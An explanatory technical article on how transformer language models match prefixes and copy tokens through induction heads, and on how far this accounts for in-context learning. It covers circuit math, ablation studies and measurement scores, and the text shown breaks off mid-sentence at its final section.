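# Prefix matching and in-context learning in language models

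## What is being explained, and what would count as an explanation

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from what is in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, if a user types a few countries with their capitals and then one more country, the model will usually give the right capital. Prefix matching is the simpler ability to find an earlier place in the prompt that matches the latest token or tokens, and to attend to the token that came next there. Combined with copying, which raises the probability of the attended token, it lets a model repeat a passage that has appeared only once in the prompt.

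Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning comes down to matching and copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, the components that do both, might produce most of it in large models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still calls them "particularly important for in-context learning", whereas *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that success on tasks taught by example depends mainly on other components. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from ambiguities in "in-context learning" and "explains". The evidence is hard to weigh without first separating the senses of each term.

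### The parts of a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, "all" has probability 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start.

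Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "all" does follow, the loss at that token is about 0.82. If the model had given the right token a probability of only 0.08, the loss would be about 2.5, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, to lower this loss over a very large body of text. (Most of the parameters are weights, and the literature on in-context learning uses the two words almost interchangeably.) The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so whatever a model picks up from a prompt must lie in the computation it runs over that prompt.

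A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Much of the evidence on copying comes from Pythia, a family of openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 144 intermediate checkpoints. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) covers eight Pythia sizes at 18 checkpoints each, from the untrained network to the finished one. Researchers can use such a series to tell when an ability appears, at least to within the gap between two checkpoints.

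Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer contains a feedforward network (or multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives each earlier token a weight and brings over information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) write the vector after a layer as the vector before it, plus the outputs of that layer's feedforward network and all its heads. After the last layer, a decoder turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Todd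 and colleagues studied, has 28 layers of 16 heads, 448 in total.

Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace a single head's term with zero or an average value and see what the model can no longer do. This method is called ablation, and the case for and against copying relies heavily on it.

### A prompt that copying solves and a prompt that it does not

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, test copying with strings of random tokens, of which this is one:

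> Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids

The right continuation is "node", which followed the same three tokens at the start of the prompt. A mechanism that finds the earlier match, attends to the token after it and raises that token's probability will get the answer. The model has to use the prompt because knowledge of English doesn't help and the training text is very unlikely to have contained this string.

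Now take an example from Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

The answer here is "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. A search for earlier text that matches the latest token finds two colons, one followed by "Athens" and the other by "Beijing". Copying either would produce a capital city, but the wrong one. To answer correctly, a model has to infer the relation from the two pairs, then retrieve the city that has that relation to Egypt from its weights, where pretraining stored it. Copying might still help, perhaps by indicating that a city name belongs after the colon, but it cannot supply the name.

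Todd and colleagues describe this contrast as one between extractive and abstractive tasks. In an extractive task, the answer appears somewhere in the prompt and the model only has to retrieve it. An abstractive task requires an answer that the prompt does not contain. Their collection of more than 40 tasks includes both kinds. Naming capitals, translating words and giving antonyms are abstractive, while picking the fruit out of a list of animals, or the person's name out of a sentence, is extractive. Some evidence suggests that models also process the two kinds of task differently. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that models could still do an extractive task after a large share of their feedforward networks was removed, but that the same removals damaged performance on an abstractive task. This would be expected if stored knowledge matters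 for abstractive answers and moving information between positions is nearly enough for extractive ones.

Literal matching cannot solve every extractive task. In another prompt from Şahin and colleagues, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer is "pen". The task is extractive because "pen" is in the prompt, but exact prefix matching would give "foil", the word that followed the earlier colon. To answer correctly, the model needs to pick up the rule that the answer is the first item of the list.

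Conversely, some tasks classed as abstractive leave room for copying. In sentiment analysis, for example, the only labels are "positive" and "negative", so the correct one has almost certainly appeared among the examples in the prompt. A model could score fairly well by repeating labels it has seen. Şahin and colleagues guard against this with a second version of each test, in which none of the worked examples has the same answer as the question. Without such a precaution, scores on abstractive tasks may partly reflect copying.

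### Two meanings of in-context learning

In the more common usage, in-context learning means learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) takes this definition, and a description of two nested loops, from the work on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to the ability. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the weights. While the model processes a prompt, the inner loop adapts the model's internal state to the task without changing the weights. The natural measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions that a model answers correctly after seeing the examples.

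Olsson and colleagues instead defined in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss as the context gets longer. In most text, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context to go on. They chose this definition because it captures a model's overall ability to use context and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

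In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) favour a broad definition. They count any case where context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions as in-context learning of some kind, which makes learning from worked examples a rather narrow special case. The spectrum begins with simple memory, such as reproducing an item after a delay, and includes following instructions, continuing a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. By this standard, repeating a random string is already a minimal form of in-context learning.

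The choice of meaning can matter in practice, although Olsson and colleagues took general loss to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks, in which case either measure would do. Ordinary text is full of repetition. Of the 41.7 billion tokens on which Şahin and colleagues trained their models, 31.7% completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context window. A model that learns to copy will do better on many of those tokens, and since a longer context holds more to copy from, its loss will be lower later in the text, whether or not it has become any better at learning tasks. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two measures in 12 models. Removing the heads that carry a summary of the task greatly reduced few-shot accuracy but reduced the fall in loss much less. Removing copying heads tended to do the opposite, although the contrast on loss appeared only in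 the larger models and shrank again as size increased further.

The strength of the claim that copying explains in-context learning depends on what "in-context learning" means. If it means falling loss, the claim is at least partly true almost by definition, and the open question is how much of the fall copying explains. The claim is a bold conjecture if the term covers tasks such as naming capitals after two examples, because copying cannot by itself produce the answer. Niu and colleagues take a middle position. They think the ability to replicate patterns from context is intuitively a prerequisite for performing tasks, but that too many intermediate steps are missing to treat the two as equivalent.

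### Three readings of "explains"

The claim under examination has three parts. Language models can copy structured sequences, meaning sequences whose continuation follows from a pattern inside them, and they can do so across a wide range of model sizes. They get better at it with training. And this ability has a tight connection with in-context learning. Random strings like the one above are the simplest test of the first two parts. Niu and colleagues also use a harder variant, with different random tokens inserted into the two occurrences of the pattern, so that the model has to match across a gap. Anyone with a set of models and checkpoints can measure these things. The trouble lies in the "tight connection", which could mean at least the following:

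1. **Working reading.** When a trained model answers, its copying heads do the work.
2. **Developmental reading.** Copying is a step that training must pass through before in-context learning can appear.
3. **Predictive reading.** How well a model copies predicts how well it learns in context.

None of these claims implies the others. A network might need copying to begin learning in context but later stop relying on it. It might rely on copying heads even though different training would have produced the same ability in another way. And copying might predict in-context skill only because both increase with network size.

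The obvious evidence for the working reading comes from ablating induction heads and comparing the effect with that of ablating other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a clear example. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, and a model of 3 billion did much worse than before, though still better than chance. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the models rely on induction heads for that task, but it does not show that they rely on them for naming capitals.

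Comparing the removal of copying heads with the removal of random heads is not enough, either. Yin and Steinhardt found that heads with high copying scores also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. Removing the best copiers may therefore remove some task-carrying heads too, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of copying. A fair test has to leave in place the heads that score high on both measures. Finding no damage does not rule out a role for copying, because if many heads copy, those that remain can do the same job.

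Observing that the mechanism is active in a model is also not enough. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the pretraining text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot results did not reliably improve. Sabry and Belz therefore distinguish a mechanism that is merely visible from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that performance depends on it. Only a load-bearing mechanism would support the working reading.

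Ablating a finished model cannot settle the developmental reading, which concerns how the model came to work as it does. Checkpoints saved during training come closer to settling it. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, and they conjecture that copying helps the model develop the more complex mechanism. But the same order would appear if copying were simply easier to learn. Niu and colleagues also point out that an ability may seem to emerge abruptly because the checkpoints are too far apart to show its growth.

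Şahin and colleagues argue that testing the developmental reading requires an intervention on training itself. The experimenter trains a model under conditions that discourage copying, confirms that its copying is weak, and checks whether and when abstractive abilities appear. If they appear at the usual time, copying was not a necessary step, or at least not copying as strong as ordinary training produces. A delay would suggest that copying helps but is not necessary. If they never appear, the developmental reading gains considerable support, provided that the intervention did not also remove something else those abilities depend on. Checking this requires a comparison with a model that loses the same amount of training signal at randomly chosen places.

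The predictive reading makes the weakest claim, since it isn't causal, but it would be useful if true, because tests with random strings are easy to run and a model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers. The evidence for it is easy to overrate, however. Larger models and later checkpoints do better at most things, so a high correlation between copying and few-shot accuracy across a mixed collection of models would not be surprising. Few-shot accuracy might well correlate with spelling in the same collection. A better test is whether, among models of the same size and amount of training, those that copy better also learn better from examples. The answer may well differ between extractive and abstractive tasks, which is a reason to report the two separately.

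## How attention heads match a prefix and copy what followed

All three readings refer to the same mechanism, in which two attention heads in different layers work together to match a prefix and copy what followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by analyzing transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward networks. These models are too small to be useful but simple enough that a researcher can multiply out the weights and see what each head does.

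### What a single head computes

A head's weights settle two separate matters: which positions it draws on, and what it carries over from them. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

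$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head its query-key circuit. The other half, the output-value circuit, determines what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

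$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The decoder uses a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in the vocabulary, then applies another softmax. A head copies when its output-value circuit, followed by $W_U$, mainly raises the score of the token it attends to.

### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose the prompt is A B C D A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, and the right continuation is B.

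A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are, and writes the previous token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. Position 2 then holds its own token, B, and a record that the previous token was A. Position 3 likewise holds C and a record that the previous token was B. The token and the record occupy different directions of the vector, so a later head can read one without the other.

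The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from the marks and its query from the present token. At the final A the query therefore fits a key that means "I follow A", and only position 2 has one. Write $e_A$ for the vector that stands for A, and $P$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. The mark at position 2 is $P e_A$, and its contribution to the score is

$$s_{5,2} = e_A^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, P\, e_A$$

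The same token appears at both ends of this expression, whereas at position 3 the right-hand end would be $e_B$. So the induction head only needs weights that make the product large when the two tokens are identical and small when they differ. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head contributes to the keys of another.

With made-up scores, the induction head's attention from the last A might look like this:

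| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | "I follow A" | 4 | 0.93 |
| 3 | C | "I follow B" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | D | "I follow C" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | A | "I follow D" | 0 | 0.02 |

The attention on B is $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or about 0.93. Suppose that copying adds five times the attention weight to a token's output score, and that the rest of the model gives every token a score of zero. B gains 4.66, C and D gain 0.09 each, and A, which occurs twice, gains 0.17. If the vocabulary were just the five letters A to E, the probability of B would rise from 0.20 to 0.96, and the loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.04. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same boost would raise B's probability only to about 0.002. Reaching 0.96 would take a boost of about 14, which several induction heads could supply together, since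 their outputs add up.

The calculation doesn't depend on what A and B are, or on whether they ever occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for matrices that map tokens to themselves. Such a matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. The induction heads had extremely positive eigenvalues in both the query-key and the output-value circuit. The researchers did not consider this proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

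Other small models develop the same division of labour. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer network trained on a matching task formed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second, just as the loss dropped. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output but kept their effect on the second layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads in that model contributed almost entirely through what they passed to the induction heads, although earlier in training they had also helped on their own.

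In a fuller transformer, a third component is also necessary. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters, trained on English. When they set the output of its first feedforward network to zero, one induction head's attention to the correct token on repeated random text fell from 0.70 to 0.03, and the previous-token head also failed. Both heads recovered when they replaced the network's output with its average, the same vector at every position. This is probably because a previous-token head must respond only to the positions of tokens, and a constant vector gives it something to match at every position.

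Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the whole circuit by hand into an untrained model, using a few statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words of English, the model with the handmade circuit reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 70.5. A model that started with the trained network's layers reached 70.9, and one that started from random weights reached 88.4. The description of the circuit therefore probably left out nothing essential.

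### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has added information to position 2, so the key there can reflect only B and its position. The head can attend from the last A to the first A because the tokens match, but it then copies A. It can attend to B only if training has already linked A with B in the weights, which does not help with a new pair. A head that always attended three places back would get this example right, but the distance between repeats varies in real text.

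Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models learn skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely. Ten of the 12 heads in one such model copied earlier tokens, but only to places where the statistics of the training text already made them plausible. The query-key circuit relates the earlier token to the current one, and the output-value circuit relates the earlier token to the next one, but no part of the head relates all three. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

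In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that any one-layer model that solves the task must have a size that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. They define size as the number of heads, times the dimension of the model's vectors, times the number of bits in each number it computes with. A two-layer model can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits per number that grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

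In their proof, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice does not know which one, so any message that always lets Bob answer must contain at least $k$ bits. The proof interleaves Alice's bits with filler tokens, puts a question mark just before the bit Bob wants, and ends the sequence with another question mark. An induction head at the end should output the wanted bit. In a one-layer model, attention is a weighted average, and Alice can add up her tokens' share of it without knowing where the earlier question mark is. She could then send Bob a few numbers per head, and he could finish the calculation. If the model always gave the right answer, those numbers would have to contain at least $k$ bits, so the model would have to be large.

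The theorem is about how a model's size must grow with input length, and it rules out less for ordinary models than its title might suggest. A single layer with 12 heads, a dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers has a size of nearly 150,000 in this sense, so the bound does not rule out success on an input of 2,000 tokens. It matters more in practice that training does not find such solutions. Single-layer models failed the task in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer language models.

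### Matching more than one token

In the table above, the last A also carries a mark, "I follow D", which the induction head did not use. A head that used it could require the earlier A to have followed D too. This would help in ordinary text, where one common word matches in too many places. Even the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues had some of this ability. In a corrected version of their analysis, two induction heads use both the previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

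Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found a clear case in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. They trained it on strings from small artificial languages, with a new language in every prompt, so that the model had to work out from the context which symbols could follow which. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the previous token. Because the layer 3 head reads a position that already carries a mark from layer 2, it can pass on the identity of the token two places back. The head in layer 5 then matches both. Given A B C … A B, it attends to C. For a prefix of $n$ tokens, a head of this kind attends from position $i$ to position $j$ only if

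$$x_{i-k} = x_{j-1-k} \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \ldots, n-1$$

where $x$ now stands for the tokens themselves. Akyürek and colleagues call these n-gram heads.

The models' predictions also resembled the counts such heads would produce. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A two-layer transformer was closer to a program that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last token (0.20) than to one that does the same for the last two tokens (0.25). A 12-layer transformer was closer to the two-token program (0.21) than to the true language (0.36), so it seems to have relied more on counting matches than on reconstructing the language's rules.

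Stacking previous-token heads is only one way to build longer matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) contains a proof that two layers are enough for a prefix of any length, where an earlier construction with one head per layer had used three. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give explicit weights for a version with parallel heads. In its first layer, one head copies the token one place back, another the token two places back, and so on up to $k$. A single head in the second layer compares all $k$ with the prompt's last $k$ tokens and gives each candidate position $s$ a weight of

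$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big)$$

where $M_s$ is the set of places at which the two contexts agree, and $\beta_r$ is how much agreement at place $r$ counts. The model then adds up the weights behind each possible next token.

A partial match therefore has some influence. Suppose $k$ is 2, both $\beta$s are 2, and the prompt ends in D A. A token that earlier followed D A has a weight of $e^4$, about 54.6, while one that followed C A has a weight of $e^2$, about 7.4. If B followed D A once and E followed C A once, B receives 88% of their combined weight. But if E followed C A eight times, E's total weight is about 59, which exceeds B's. With very large $\beta$s, only complete matches would count, and the head would tally the tokens that had followed them. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on suitable artificial sequences, and the models developed the predicted attention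 patterns.

Multi-token matching also occurs in a full-sized language model reading ordinary prose. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and measured how much each of the 1,024 heads attended to tokens that followed an earlier match, relative to that head's average attention at the same distance. The attention was 1.71 times the average after a one-token match, 3.80 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. In one strongly matching head, the ratios were 21, 176 and 147.

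Oskin interprets this as the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues describe. The step from one token to two fits that well, but the third token adds little, and in the strongest head it adds nothing. Either the third token counts for much less or attention is already close to its ceiling by then. The whole pattern is also a small part of the model's activity. After excluding attention that heads place on tokens they take nothing from, the token after the last occurrence of the current one receives only 1.7% of the remaining attention. This small share can still matter a great deal for words that repeat.

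### Repeats inside repeats

The context that decides between two continuations is sometimes itself part of a larger pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* examines this case with sequences built in levels. For example, the tokens a, b and c can form three chunks, α (a b c), β (b c a) and γ (c b a). A second-order sequence strings such chunks together in random order. The token after b then depends on the chunk, since it is c in α and β but a in γ. Even matching two tokens is not always enough to predict the next one. The pair c b is followed by a inside γ but by c where α ends and β begins, and a third token is needed to distinguish the two cases.

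In a third-order sequence, the chunks are arranged into larger chunks, such as α γ β, β α γ and γ α β, which are then shuffled. To predict what comes after α, a model has to identify which larger chunk that α is in.

In the main experiments, each second-order sequence used eight tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary and arranged in four different orders. Each order occurred eight times, for a total of 256 tokens. Third-order sequences used four tokens and were 512 tokens long. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and repeated the main analyses on four others: Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All the Qwen2.5 models learned to predict the sequences accurately from the prompt alone, and the ablation results above showed that they relied on induction heads to do so.

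Some of those heads were static and others adaptive. Static induction heads, in the earlier layers, attended to the tokens that had followed previous occurrences of the current token, in any chunk. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly favoured the continuations from the right kind of chunk as the prompt went on. The same difference appeared in English text. In one prompt, the writer mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then said that seeing the Alamo had made them realize how much they liked "San". At that last "San", an adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both. A set of 32 such prompts gave the same result.

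Since a head's weights do not change while it reads, something in the prompt must be supplying the extra information. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. For several heads, which they call context-matching heads, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time on second-order chunks. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. When they set its output to zero, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the correct chunk. The removed head had apparently been passing on more than the previous token. This makes sense if the previous position already carries information about earlier tokens, because a chain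 of such heads can then relay context from further back.

Setting all the context-matching heads to zero sharply reduced accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random heads did much less damage, so these heads matter. It is less certain what information they pass on. A head could detect that two neighbouring chunks are alike without identifying which chunk the current one is. An induction head that matched a long enough run of preceding tokens would also pick the right continuation, and its attention would also improve over the prompt as more complete matches became available. The adaptive heads may only be doing the multi-token matching described above, with a longer prefix.

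### Where matching and copying break down

If A has come before B twice and before E once, a head that matches only A will divide its attention between B and E two to one. This is sensible when the next token is random, but it is a poor guide when something else in the text determines it. The word "the" in a novel is an extreme case. Oskin compared the earlier occurrence selected by 16 copying heads in Mistral-7B with the one that had the longest run of matching words before it. The two were the same only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, copying from the heads' selection reproduced the model's prediction and copying from the longest match did not. In those cases, the selected occurrence usually shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, after "said the", the heads selected the "the" in "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads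 seem to select occurrences that involve the same scene or the same person, though Oskin did not remove any of them to check that the model depends on this.

Extra tokens inside a pattern can also prevent a match. Suppose the prompt contains p q x r and later p q y, where x and y are unrelated insertions and the correct next token is r. A single-token match fails because the latest token, y, has not occurred before. The partial matching of D'Angelo and colleagues can still succeed, because q is two places before r in the first passage and two places before the token to be predicted in the second. But if the second passage has two insertions, q is three places before the token to be predicted, so its position no longer matches and this construction fails too.

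Matching can also fail when the later passage uses different words for the same thing. Oskin planted items in long documents and asked the model about them. When the question repeated an item's name, the model answered correctly about nine times in ten, even 32,000 tokens later. When the question only described the item, the model did as well at 1,000 tokens but almost never answered correctly at 32,000.

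When the latest token has not appeared earlier, induction heads have nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues observed that they then attend to the first token of the prompt, whose value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing. In Mistral-7B, about 60% of all attention goes to positions like this, where it has little effect. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a start token can be slightly more useful by adding the same small amount of probability to every token in the vocabulary. A model with this feature gives unseen continuations some probability, but has no basis for ranking one unseen token above another.

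That is not enough for the capitals prompt, where "Cairo" would get the same small share as every other absent word. Better context matching would not obviously help either, since it improves the choice among earlier continuations, all of which are wrong here. The paper that reported the adaptive heads leaves open whether their circuit could infer abstract relations between tokens from a few examples.

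## How copying and in-context learning are measured

Researchers need to measure matching, copying and in-context learning separately to find out how much of in-context learning the first two explain. They can score individual heads by where they attend and what they write, or whole models by what they predict. These scores often rise together in ordinary training, so researchers may be tempted to use one as a proxy for another.

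### Where a head attends

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the right place when a random sequence occurs twice. The researcher draws a span of $s$ random tokens and gives it to the model twice in a row. In the second copy, token $i$ of the span is at position $s+i$. The token that followed its first occurrence is at position $i+1$. If $A_{jk}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$, the score is

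$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

If the span is A B C D, the model reads A B C D A B C D. A head might give 0.9 of its attention to the first B when it reads the second A, 0.8 to the first C when it reads the second B, and 0.4 to the first D when it reads the second C. Its score is the average, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or 0.7. With a span of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so a high score is very unlikely to occur by chance.

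The test sequences differ between papers. Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. Olsson and colleagues use 25 tokens in four copies, with a start token in front because heads usually attend to it by default. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, use 50 tokens in four copies and leave out the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. With four copies, a token in the last one can divide its attention among three correct targets, so scores from different setups are not directly comparable. No natural cutoff separates induction heads from other heads. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads, so every model has some by definition.

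A prefix-matching score can easily be off by one position and credit a head that attends from the second A to the first A instead of to the B after it. *HeadMem* (2026) therefore reports a separate duplicate-token score for attention to the earlier occurrence. It applies both scores to heads that models use to retrieve relevant parts of a text. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads mostly attend to the token after the match, whereas in Qwen2.5 they attend to the matching token. Published definitions do not always distinguish these two targets. Doan and colleagues first describe their score as attention to the token about to come, and later as attention to the current token's earlier occurrence.

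A head could also get a perfect score on the basic test without matching anything. Both copies have the same length, so the right target is always exactly $s-1$ positions back, and a head that always attended that far back would find it. Such a head is not very plausible at a distance of 49 tokens, but varying the span length would rule it out.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) compared scores on random sequences with scores on well-formed prompts and found a similar distribution across heads. This suggests that tests on random tokens are informative about where heads attend on real input, but it doesn't show what the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

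### What a head writes

The copying score concerns the other half of the head, its output-value circuit. Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens and pass the head's output directly through the decoder's matrix to see how much it adds to each token's output score. They subtract the mean over the vocabulary and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count. Let $g_t$ be what remains for token $t$, and let $a$ be the attended token. The share of the increase that goes to $a$, among the tokens $T$ in the sample, can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

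$$\text{Copy} = 2\,\frac{g_a}{\sum_{t \in T} g_t} - 1$$

A score of 1 means that the head raises only the token it attends to, and −1 that it raises only others.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, and a head attending to B adds 1, 6, 3 and −2 to their scores. The mean is 2, so the centred values are −1, 4, 1 and −4. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0, 4, 1 and 0. B has four-fifths of this total, which gives a copying score of 0.6. Reversing the sign of everything the head writes does not change where it attends, so its prefix-matching score stays the same. But the head now lowers B's score, and its copying score is −1.

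Some heads with high prefix-matching scores make the correct token less likely. Şahin and colleagues found two such heads among the ten highest-scoring in an ordinarily trained model with 1 billion parameters, and six among the top ten in a model they had trained in a way that discouraged copying.

Many researchers nevertheless report only the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, do so because the score correlated highly with their measure of copying. Doan and colleagues argue that almost every head copies to some extent, so the copying score does little to distinguish induction heads. Both are reasonable grounds for using attention to find candidates in an ordinary model, but weaker grounds for concluding that the candidates copy, especially in a model whose training has been altered, where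 the correlation may no longer hold. Attention alone can also be a poor guide to how heads develop. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that promote induction heads, and a probe limited to attention did worse than one that covered the whole head.

The copying score has limitations too. Because it is a ratio, a head that raises the right token slightly can score as high as one that raises it a great deal. The score also covers only the direct path from the head to the output, so it misses whatever the head contributes through later layers. Aoyama and colleagues note the same limitation in their similar measure.

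A low prefix-matching score does not rule out copying, either. Şahin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for attention to the usual position. The scores fell, but the model still learned to repeat random tokens, because its heads read the information from a neighbouring position instead.

### Whether the model completes a repeat

It is therefore useful to test the whole model, whatever its heads are doing. Şahin and colleagues give it a random span of 25 tokens, followed by the same span without its last token, and check whether it supplies the missing one. For $N$ such strings, the repetition accuracy is

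$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{r}^{(n)} = r_s^{(n)}\big]$$

where $r_s^{(n)}$ is the last token of the $n$th span, $\hat{r}^{(n)}$ is the token the model considers most probable, and the bracketed term counts 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. If the model gets three strings out of four right, its accuracy is 75%. The copying test of Niu and colleagues, which the example with "node" illustrated, follows the same logic but puts other random tokens between the two occurrences. They run 1,000 examples per setting.

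Random tokens make it practically impossible for the model to complete a string from memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible spans of five tokens and more than $10^{117}$ of 25. Repeated English is a weaker test because a model can predict "time" after "once upon a" without an earlier copy. When Şahin and colleagues tested repeated passages of natural text, they also gave the model each passage only once to measure how often it predicted the last token correctly without the repetition.

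Accuracy counts only how often the model ranks the correct token first, so it can miss progress. Suppose the correct token ranks second, second, third and fifth on four strings. Accuracy is zero, but the mean rank is 3, compared with around 25,000 for an untrained model with the same vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues report both measures for this reason, and accuracy improved slightly later in training than mean rank did. A sudden jump in accuracy may therefore be the end of a more gradual improvement.

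The result also depends on which random tokens the experimenter draws. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters completed between 98.6% and 99.9% of strings made of common whole words. The models did worse on tokens taken from successive bands of the vocabulary list, and accuracy generally fell further down the list. Tokens further down tend to be rarer, because the procedure that builds the list adds common sequences first. High accuracy also doesn't identify the mechanism, since any circuit that reproduces the missing token will pass.

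### How far the loss falls

For in-context learning in the broad sense, the usual measure is the token-loss difference. With $L_t$ for the average loss at token $t$ over many texts, it is

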